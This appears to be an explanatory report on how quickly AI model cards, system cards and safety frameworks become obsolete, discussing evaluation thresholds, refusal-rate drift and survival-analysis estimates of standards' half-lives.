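# How quickly AI evaluation and disclosure standards become obsolete

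## What AI disclosure standards are and who relies on them

An AI disclosure standard is a set of rules, or a template, for what a developer must report about an AI system. Some standards began as researchers' proposals, which companies adopt voluntarily. Others are companies' own published policies, and a few are now based on law. Developers usually publish their reports on the day they release a new system. These reports provide much of the public evidence about what the most capable systems can do, how developers tested them and what safeguards apply to them. However, drafters design each standard for the kind of system that exists at the time, and the leading developers now replace their systems every few months.

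### How the documents arose

One of the earliest formats is the model card, a structured document on one trained model, its intended use and its measured performance. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a card of one to two pages. Its two worked examples covered a program that detected smiling faces in photographs and another that detected toxic comments in text. Researchers had already shown that commercial face-recognition products made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after the products were in use. The paper therefore proposed that cards report performance separately for different groups. It compares the model card to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline in medicine.

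A trained model is only one part of a product. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare it to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain from data through model to product. Meta went on to publish 22 system cards for ordinary users, mostly on how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Companies name their disclosure documents inconsistently, so the name is a poor guide to the contents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use "system card" for a long technical report, published with a release, on a system's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Microsoft puts similar material into "Transparency Notes", and Google has kept the term "model card".

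These reports have grown far beyond two pages. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each.

Even long disclosure documents can omit the conditions of a test, without which its score means little. Several research groups have responded with checklists and forms for reporting evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on the subject and drew up a short form that ties each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. They then tried to fill it in from the public documentation of existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they had to enter "N.A." for the metric of six out of eleven capability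 scores, and they recorded no safety results.

In September 2023, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. A framework is mainly a policy on conduct, but it also works as a disclosure standard because it fixes which capabilities the developer must assess and so shapes what its reports contain.

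Lawmakers then built on the companies' work. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it. The code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to defining measurable risk tiers.

### Benchmarks, dangerous-capability evaluations and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare different models' scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. Human experts average 0.221 on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1.

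A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. Benchmark scores are one kind of evidence. Anthropic also recruits experts to play attackers, an exercise known as red teaming, and has them rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. In another exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and had them plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants judged that they could not have done it without the model. Much of this testing used a version of the model with its safety training removed, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

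The results inform judgments about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability described in a safety framework as requiring stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole process without human intervention while connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at High. A model at Critical also requires safeguards during development.

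Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores. Anthropic had mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on the lower of its two biological and chemical thresholds, which concerns known weapons. The model passed the company's mark of 0.80 on both long virology tasks and beat the human experts on the virology benchmark. But on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade commercial screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, and treated the threshold as crossed.

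Outsiders sometimes read the same evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's system card review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the procedure as collecting a great deal of data and then deciding by feel. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's biological rating of Mythos 5.2 but objected to its decision that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in its September card, partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace attributable to AI. Days before Mowshowitz wrote, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Readers who are told only that a model is below the threshold can't tell how close it is, so they need the evidence behind the rating as well.

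### The standard, the report and the system

Public discussion of AI transparency often conflates a standard, a developer's report under that standard, and the system the report describes. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, with a cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, is a convenient example for distinguishing the three.

The standard here is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that defines thresholds in each of three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

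The report is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Its structure follows the framework closely, with a chapter for each category and, in biology, separate sections for the tests relevant to a High rating and to a Critical rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings, which were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry for both models, and High in AI self-improvement for Astra but not Sol.

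People use a model as part of a system. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models are available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex, and through an interface that other companies use to build their own products. The model has different tools and instructions in each place, so one card covers several systems.

Problems can start in any of these layers. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, records problems in two of them. On September 22, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. That error was in the report alone. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. This time the report had been accurate, but OpenAI had built a new system around the model. In the same card, OpenAI explained that it had dropped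 two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants hostile instructions in material a model reads. Recent models had saturated these tests, scoring so high that the results no longer distinguished one model from another. If OpenAI had kept them, readers would have learned very little even from an accurate report on an unchanged system. Only this last kind of failure lies in the requirement itself, so correcting or updating the report can't fix it.

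*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. In the card for the previous pair, Anthropic ran some tests on one configuration and some on the other, and labeled which was which. A company that buys Fable and overlooks the labels may end up studying results for Mythos, which it can't use without approval.

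### Who uses the reports

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a broad audience, from engineers choosing between models to people affected by a model's output, who might use a card to seek a remedy. The audience for today's reports is at least as mixed, and its members have different decisions to make.

Regulators have to decide whether a developer has followed its own framework and whether its risk ratings are credible. To do this, they need the evidence behind each threshold decision in a form they can compare across companies. Dhar and colleagues found that inconsistent formats and indicators hinder this comparison.

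Outside evaluators such as METR use disclosures to decide what to test next and whether they agree with the company's conclusion. They need to know exactly which version of the model was tested, with which tools, and whether safeguards were on. Anthropic considers external testers' work in its launch decisions, and it cited METR's testing to support its low rating of the risk from automated research.

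A bank or hospital considering buying an AI system wants to know whether the system is reliable enough for a given task and when staff must check its output. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the description of known limitations the most useful part of a card for such buyers, because they can add their own controls around each weakness. The buyers' procurement and legal staff will also want to know where the training data came from.

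Researchers use the reports to follow progress over time, but the reports often lack the continuity this requires. Campsie and colleagues found that companies test different things and, even on a shared benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. OpenAI cautions readers against directly comparing the scores in a new card with those in earlier ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change in between.

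These needs conflict. Replacing a saturated test with a harder one helps an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but it prevents a researcher following a trend from comparing new results with earlier ones. A buyer may still find the old test sufficient, because it shows that a product meets a minimum standard. Whether a requirement is still fit for use therefore depends on whose decision it informs.

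### The pace of change

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on December 11, 2025. Between July 9 and November 17, 2026, it published three more full cards, for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, as well as the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic moved at a similar pace. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 is dated June 9, the card for Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and Fable 5.2 came out on November 9.

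Capability rose just as fast. In July OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. Eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, given the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. By November OpenAI was also releasing a model rated High in self-improvement. Benchmark scores neared or reached their maximum over the same months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

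The 2019 model card, the company frameworks that began in 2023 and the laws that followed are all based on the AI systems their drafters knew. The questions are how long such a standard keeps giving regulators, evaluators, buyers and researchers the information they need, whether anyone can measure how quickly it stops doing so, and whether planned revisions or expiry dates would help.

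## What it means for a standard to be obsolete

An item in a disclosure standard is obsolete when it once gave readers the information they needed for a stated use but no longer does because AI systems or knowledge about them has changed. An item is any requirement a developer can answer separately, such as a checklist line, a threshold or a required test.

*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviewed 62 works on obsolete legal rules published since 1930 and found few definitions of obsolescence, most of them too vague or too narrow to apply. Salvador proposes that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined the assumptions behind it, making it less likely to do more good than harm. For example, New York law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, which assumes that a person is steering. That assumption is false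 in a self-driving car. A disclosure item, unlike a traffic law, only has to inform someone, so one can check whether it works without first settling what is good for society.

### The conditions in the definition

A disclosure item can become obsolete only if it once worked. Schwartz and Scott (2021), in *Obsolescence*, apply the word to contract rules that were efficient when courts created them but now solve only past problems. To show that a disclosure item once worked, an evaluator has to know what it was for. Mitchell and colleagues stated the purpose of many lines of the model card. Readers can use the model's date to infer which techniques and data its developers probably had available. The version number lets them match known bugs to the right model. The "model type" line, with answers such as "naive Bayes classifier" or "convolutional neural network", shows engineers what assumptions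 are built into the model.

The item must also have stopped working for that use, which is usually a matter of degree, and a change in the systems or in what people know about them must have caused the failure. New technology alone doesn't make a rule obsolete. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003) points out that most technological developments don't require the law to change. Killing someone with a newly designed device, for example, is still murder. Similarly, a line giving an address for questions about the model is as useful for a 2026 agent as it was for a 2019 smile detector. Salvador accepts any kind of change as a cause, including a shift in moral values. The condition used here is narrower and excludes cases in which the systems stayed the same but readers began to want something else.

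### How items become obsolete

Sometimes the thing the item describes no longer exists in the same form. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, observed that technology can make a law's categories meaningless by changing the facts the law takes for granted. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for a single trained model, but many companies now sell agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents and warned that behavior critical to safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities. One of the 30, HubSpot's Breeze, lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models. Each business decides what triggers its agent and which actions need a person's approval. The business can't learn how its agent will behave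 from the OpenAI model's card, even if the card is accurate, because, as *Policy Cards* (2025) notes, agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operating constraints. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30.

In other cases developers can still answer the question, but readers no longer learn much from the answer. For nearly every large language model, the answer to "model type" is now "transformer", the standard design, which doesn't help an engineer choose between two such models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, notes that developers have also moved away from the plain transformer, so readers need more detail than a general label. Saturated tests also no longer help readers tell models apart.

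A standard can also lack a question that readers have come to need. Dhar and colleagues note that the model card has a section on ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations, which are central to reporting on general-purpose models. Wan and colleagues found that their 2023 questions did not cover synthetic data (training data that developers generate with other models). Salvador would call this a gap and reserve "obsolete" for a rule that exists and fails. The distinction is useful because every item in such a standard may still work even though the standard's coverage has become obsolete, so checking the items one at a time would not reveal the problem.

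Thresholds can become obsolete when models pass them. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and chemistry, and it gave GPT-6.2 the same rating in November 2026. The rating still triggers safeguards, but evaluators can't use it to tell which of the two models is more dangerous.

A threshold can also be impossible to apply directly. OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and the most direct test is a trial with novices. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial of this kind on laboratory work relevant to virology. The trial used models from mid-2025 and found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so few participants in either group completed the whole procedure that an effect would have been hard to detect. Such trials are slow and expensive, and ethics restricts what they can cover. A developer that releases a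 new model every few months can hardly run one each time, so it has to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a model meets a threshold for real-world help.

Lastly, researchers may develop a better method. WMDP-Bio is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that many researchers have used as a stand-in for a model's ability to assist misuse. Newer tests are closer to practical laboratory work. ABC-Bench, for example, includes programming liquid-handling laboratory robots. A developer could still report a WMDP-Bio score, and readers could still compare it with older ones. But the score is now less useful as a measure of danger, partly because the virology trial showed a gap between what models know and how much they help in a laboratory. That finding would have made the score less useful even if no developer had released another model.

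### Failures that resemble obsolescence

The number of revisions to a standard is a poor measure of how much of it was obsolete, as the transparency index shows. Wan and colleagues score companies on 100 indicators. The index used the same 100 in 2023 and 2024, but for the 2025 edition the team kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Counting every revision as a sign of obsolescence would imply that 91% of the index became obsolete in about two years, which the team's stated reasons for the changes don't support.

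Some revisions responded to new technology, as with synthetic data, but others repaired indicators that had been weak from the beginning. The old indicator on capabilities awarded a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, and the team came to regard answers as broad as "text generation" as useless. The index had also never made clear how much detail an outsider needs to reproduce a test, which the 2025 edition fixes by requiring published code and prompts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) traces the distinction between "rules born bad" and "good rules gone bad" to a 1993 article on bureaucracy by Bozeman. Only a good rule gone bad can be obsolete. Replacing a rule that was born bad corrects a drafting mistake, so it is not evidence of how fast AI is changing.

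The team also made some indicators easier to satisfy. Companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, so the team, partly on the basis of conversations with them, asked for the five largest sources of training data instead of every source. A company that trains its model on another firm's cloud service can now earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. These may be sensible compromises, since a partial answer is better than none. But a researcher who wanted the full list of sources in 2023 had just as much use for it in 2025, so the original indicator was not obsolete, only too hard to enforce. The same distinction matters in disputes over companies that loosen their own safety policies and cite changed circumstances.

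Non-compliance also differs from obsolescence. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. The index is voluntary, so the company broke no rule, but readers lost information that was still useful. Salvador counts falling compliance as a form of obsolescence when changed circumstances cause it, and gives the example of copyright law after the internet made copying cheap. That is reasonable for a law meant to restrain behavior, but applied to disclosure it would let developers make an awkward question obsolete by refusing to answer it.

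### An outdated report under a sound standard

Reports go out of date much faster than the questions they address. Repeated tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization in Massachusetts, show how quickly a report can become outdated.

The BioTIER benchmark has 542 biology prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public. These range from ways to obtain dangerous pathogens to detailed virus engineering. It should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some cover sensitive subjects at a level that anyone should be able to read about. Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. They counted a response as a refusal if the developer's own filter blocked it. Otherwise, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Each model received one score for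 refusing dangerous requests and another for answering harmless ones.

The researchers tested 52 models, then retested four of them on July 2, 2026, weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the four had considerably different refusal rates for dangerous requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. An outside filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in the first run but almost all of them in July, so Google had apparently changed the safeguards around the model and not the model itself.

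SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), published on November 12, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5. The model's score for refusing dangerous requests stayed close to 99%. SecureBio again traced the difference to the filters, and Anthropic stated in its next model card that it had been reducing false alarms. Grok 4.7's refusals of dangerous requests have fallen from 88.5% to about 80% since early October.

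Suppose a university had read the October figure for Opus 5.5 and rejected the model as too restrictive for its biology students. By November 5 that figure was out of date, but the share of harmless biology questions that a model answers still mattered to the university. It needed a new measurement of the same item. *Version Drift*, an essay on evaluation practice, calls an evaluation "a dated observation" and lists several things that can change behind an unchanged product name. The developer may replace the model or alter the instructions and filters around it. Someone may rebuild the document collection it searches or revise the test. Marshall and colleagues ruled out a revised test by keeping the prompts and grading fixed.

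The BioTIER results do point to one weakness in the standards themselves. SecureBio notes that model cards describe safeguards only at launch or just before it. A requirement to report a refusal rate once, at launch, is adequate if safeguards then stay the same. If developers keep adjusting them, the standard should also require developers to say when they will measure again. A single outdated figure is a problem with one report, but when figures regularly go out of date within weeks, the rule about when to report has become obsolete, even though refusal rates are still worth reporting.

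### Items that nobody fills in and items that nobody uses

A disclosure item is not obsolete just because few developers fill it in. One example is train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. Wan and colleagues added an indicator for it in 2025, and none of the 13 companies they scored disclosed it adequately. A truthful answer would still be useful, because without it readers can't tell whether a high benchmark score reflects ability or memory.

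Ordinary model cards show a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses, an item in Mitchell and colleagues' original template. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found cards weak on limitations and evaluation procedures, which companies building on a model particularly need to know. An empty field would show that a standard is obsolete only if some change had made a truthful answer impossible or useless.

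The opposite case is an item that everyone fills in and nobody uses. Whether it is obsolete depends on why nobody uses it. If engineers once used the "model type" line to choose between models and stopped because the answers became identical, the line is obsolete for that choice. If no reader ever had a use for an item, it was faulty from the start. If the answer would change a buyer's decision but is hard to find in a 30,000-word card, the item is sound and the document is badly organized.

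Disuse can also be temporary. In a 1977 case that Salvador cites, an English court convicted the editor and publisher of a gay newspaper of blasphemous libel, more than 50 years after the previous conviction. Lawyers could easily have assumed the law would never be used again. Similarly, a model card's version number may go unread for months, until someone finds a serious bug and every customer needs to know whether they have the affected version. The test for obsolescence is therefore whether a truthful answer would help with the decision the item was meant to serve, regardless of who currently answers or reads it.

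### Whether the judgment can be objective

A serious objection is that a standard is obsolete only relative to a purpose, and people disagree about purposes, so calling it obsolete may express only the critic's preferences. Salvador concedes much of this for law. Whether a rule is obsolete often depends on what the evaluator thinks it should achieve, and lawmakers' statements of intent are usually too vague to settle the question.

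The solution is to choose the purpose first, as in BioTIER. Of the prompts that a model should refuse, 149 concern research that could be misused but that legitimate scientists also need. SecureBio holds that a model should refuse these prompts for the general public but may answer them for verified researchers. Whether a response is right therefore depends on the policy, and testing can't show which policy is better. But once a tester has chosen a policy, the score is a matter of fact. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a developer's results on the benchmark, states that the score measures refusals under the policy for general users. Readers who prefer a different policy can see that the score doesn't apply to it.

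An evaluator can test a disclosure item in the same way, by naming a reader and a decision and then checking whether truthful answers for current systems could change that decision. If the developers of two language models both report the architecture as "transformer", the item can't help an engineer choose between them, but it can still help a historian trace when developers adopted the design. An item can therefore be obsolete for one use and still informative for another. People may disagree about which reader matters more, which is a question of values, and they may lack the evidence to say how much an item still helps. But whether it helps a given reader make a given decision does not depend on the evaluator's preferences.

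Judging obsolescence by purpose only works if the evaluator chooses the purpose before looking at the result. Otherwise, a company could declare any inconvenient item obsolete by picking a purpose it no longer serves, and a critic could condemn any standard for failing at a task its drafters never gave it. The safest choice is the purpose the drafters recorded when they adopted the item. If they recorded none, the evaluator has to propose one openly, so that others can reject the purpose without disputing the facts.

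## How a rate of decay could be calculated

To calculate how fast disclosure standards decay, a researcher needs a list of items with the dates each took effect and stopped working. Some end dates will be missing because many items will still work when the study closes. Medical statisticians use survival analysis to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The method suits any event that either has or has not happened yet. StatPearls' *Survival Analysis* (2023), a chapter in a medical reference work, gives the example of days until a treated patient goes into remission.

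### Survival, hazard and half-life

Let T be the time between the day an item takes effect and the day it becomes obsolete. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that an item lasts longer than t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

If S(t) is 0.7 when t is two years, 70% of items still work two years after adoption.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which items fail at age t, among those that have lasted that long. Over a short interval of length Δ, an item that has reached age t has a probability of roughly h(t) × Δ of failing. A hazard of 0.01 per day therefore means that about 1% of the surviving items fail each day. The hazard follows from the survival function:

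h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

Here S′(t) is the slope of the survival curve at t, which is negative because the curve falls.

In the simplest model, the hazard is the same at every age. Call it λ. The survival function is then S(t) = e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The half-life is the age at which S(t) equals 1/2, and solving for it gives:

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

Radioactive atoms have a constant chance of decaying, so half are left after one half-life and a quarter after two. If the items in a standard became obsolete in the same way, one that has worked for five years would be no more likely to fail tomorrow than one adopted last week. That is a strong assumption about anything tied to a technology.

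### Items that have not failed yet

An item still in force when the study ends is a censored observation, meaning its lifetime is known only to be at least its current age. Dropping these items would make lifetimes look too short, because the longest-lived items are the most likely to still be in force. Treating them as if they had ended on the last day of the study would have the same effect.

With a constant hazard, the correct treatment is simple. An item that failed at age t contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the data. An item still working at age t contributes e^(−λt), the probability of lasting at least that long. Multiplying these terms together gives λ^d × e^(−λY), where d is the number of failures and Y is the total time that all the items spent in force, including those that never failed. The value of λ that makes this product largest is:

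λ = d / Y

A censored item therefore adds to the time in the denominator but not to the failures in the numerator.

### A worked example from a safety framework

Failure dates for individual items are hard to find, but some companies publish when they replace a whole policy. Anthropic lists the effective date of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it has had since September 2023. The half-lives below are this report's own calculations from those dates. A version's lifetime ends when the next version replaces it, and observation ends on December 6, 2026.

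| Version | Effective date | Days in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | 392 |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 167 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 44 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 286 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 37 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 27 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 43 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 151 so far (censored) |

Anthropic replaced eight versions in 1,174 days. The hazard is 8 / 1,174, or about 0.0068 per day, and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.0068, or about 102 days. Leaving out the current version's 151 days would give a half-life of 89 days.

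An estimate based on eight events is very uncertain. Average counts from 3.45 to 15.76 replacements per 1,174 days are reasonably compatible with observing eight (the exact 95% Poisson interval), so the half-life could be between about 52 and 236 days.

The result also depends on which revisions count. Counting only the major rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, raises the half-life to about 407 days, with an interval from about 113 days to 9 years. That interval is too wide to show whether the policy needs rewriting every few months or could last about a decade.

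The rate for technical standards also depends on which event is counted. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, covers 3,551 information and communication standards that international bodies issued between 1988 and 2008. It distinguishes upgrades, in which a new version succeeds an old one, from replacements, in which the body withdraws a standard that has no direct successor. Over 36,179 standard-years of observation, the bodies withdrew 1,709 versions but only 367 standards. The same formula gives a half-life of about 15 years for a version and 68 years for a standard. The 68-year figure is an extrapolation, since no standard in the sample was more than 22 years old.

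### When the hazard is not constant

Anthropic's dates don't fit a constant hazard well. The company made four revisions within 134 days of version 3.0 and none in the next 151 days. At the average rate, one would expect 0.9 revisions in 134 days, and the probability of four or more is about 1.4%. That percentage overstates the evidence against a constant hazard, because it comes from picking out the busiest stretch after seeing the dates. The faster rate of those 134 days also fits poorly, since the probability of no revisions in the next 151 days would have been about 1.1% if it had continued.

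A more likely explanation is that a major rewrite is followed by a run of small corrections, which then stops. Anthropic attributed version 3.1 partly to readers who had noticed unclear wording in version 3.0. If so, the hazard would depend on the time since the last rewrite, and a single λ would average two quite different periods.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard. StatPearls explains that earlier life tables required fixed time intervals, and that Kaplan and Meier's 1958 method removed this requirement. It recalculates survival at each age at which something failed. For each such age tᵢ, let nᵢ be the number of items that reached it and dᵢ the number that failed at it. The estimated survival at age t is the product, over every tᵢ up to t, of the share that got through:

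S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Anthropic's nine versions give the following curve.

| Age in days | Versions that reached this age | Replaced at this age | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 9 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 37 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 43 | 6 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 44 | 5 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 167 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 286 | 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 392 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The current version counts as surviving up to 151 days, then drops out of the calculation without lowering the survival curve. The curve first falls below one half at 44 days, which is the median lifetime, compared with 102 days from the constant-hazard formula. The two differ because a few versions account for most of the time. Five of the nine lasted 44 days or less, and together they were in force for only 15% of the period. The median is more useful for estimating how soon a new version is likely to change, while the average rate is better for predicting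 the number of revisions over several years.

Benchmark saturation does not follow a constant hazard either. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, based on how close the top five models' scores were. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the overall trend with age was not statistically significant. Even if every benchmark in the younger group were already two years old, a constant hazard that saturated 42.9% of them would saturate about 75% by five years, well above the observed 54.5%. Some benchmarks apparently saturate almost immediately, so those that survive their first two years are slower to saturate as a group.

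How the benchmarks were chosen may also contribute. Akhtar and colleagues took many of them from developers' reports and included these only if they appeared in at least five reports, so they could easily have missed an old benchmark that developers dropped soon after it saturated. They also observed each benchmark only once, which shows whether it had saturated but not when. A proper survival curve would need repeated readings of the same leaderboards.

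### Why revisions are a poor proxy

The calculation from Anthropic's policy measures how often the company changes a document, which may be far from how often the document stops working.

Many of Anthropic's revisions, like those to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, had nothing to do with obsolescence. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes version 3.1 as mostly clarification, and version 3.2 gave an oversight body more power over external reviews. If only half of Anthropic's eight revisions responded to obsolescence, the half-life would double to about 203 days. The pattern is similar in medicine. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of reviews of research on pregnancy and childbirth, cites earlier findings that only 3% to 9% of updated reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration changed their results or conclusions.

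The opposite error is to miss items that fail while the text stays the same. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had stopped using the placeholder tasks that version 1.0 of its policy specified for testing autonomy before it revised the policy. If a revision follows, its date gives only the latest time at which the item could have failed.

How a standard is drafted also affects the count. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate tests changed so often. A policy that names no tests doesn't need revision when a test saturates, so it will seem to last longer, although the tests used under it may be saturating as fast as before.

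Commercial interests can also speed up or slow down revision. Baron and colleagues compared ordinary standards with those that include essential patents, which anyone implementing the standard must license or infringe. Patent owners earn royalties for as long as the standard lasts. After grouping standards with similar characteristics, the researchers expected standards bodies to replace about 42 of those with patents and upgrade them about 192 times. The bodies replaced only 21 and made 350 upgrades. So two standards facing similar technical change can have very different revision histories.

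### Dating the failure itself

Medical researchers have found a way to measure obsolescence without waiting for a revision. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Systematic reviews pool the results of earlier trials to judge whether a treatment works. Each review in the sample assessed a particular drug, device or procedure, and the median review combined 13 studies with 2,663 participants.

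The team defined in advance what would count as a signal that a review needed updating, then looked for newer trials and added their results to the original analysis. A quantitative signal was a change in statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in the size of the effect, for a main outcome or for deaths. A qualitative signal was new information that would affect clinical decisions, such as evidence of harm or a markedly different view of how well the treatment worked. The team measured the time until a signal appeared, whether or not the review was later updated.

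Signals appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). A constant hazard describes the early years fairly well. With a half-life of 5.5 years, 12% of reviews would have a signal within one year and 22% within two, and the team found 15% and 23%. But 7% of the reviews already had a signal by the day of publication, which a model cannot reproduce if it assumes that every item works at the start.

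The reviews had begun to go out of date before they were published. Only 4% had a signal within a year of the end of their literature search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. AI standards require the same choice of starting date. A template that takes effect in December may describe systems its drafters examined in spring, so it would be more than six months old when it takes effect.

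Clinical guidelines had nearly the same median survival as the reviews but aged differently. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2001) assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency and estimated that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years but about half were outdated after 5.8 years. With a constant hazard and a half-life of 5.8 years, survival would have fallen to 90% within 11 months. The hazard must have been low at first and much higher later, so the half-life alone would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to rely on a two-year-old guideline.

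Researchers could study AI disclosure standards the same way. They would take items adopted over several years, write down a signal that each had become obsolete, and check for it whenever a leading developer released a model. The signal might be saturation for a required benchmark, or identical answers from every major developer for a line in a template. This approach would share the main weakness of the medical study, in which Shojania and colleagues judged the need for updating without involving specialists in each subject. A few people reading system cards could easily miss that a biology test no longer reflects laboratory practice.

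### Why items are better units than documents

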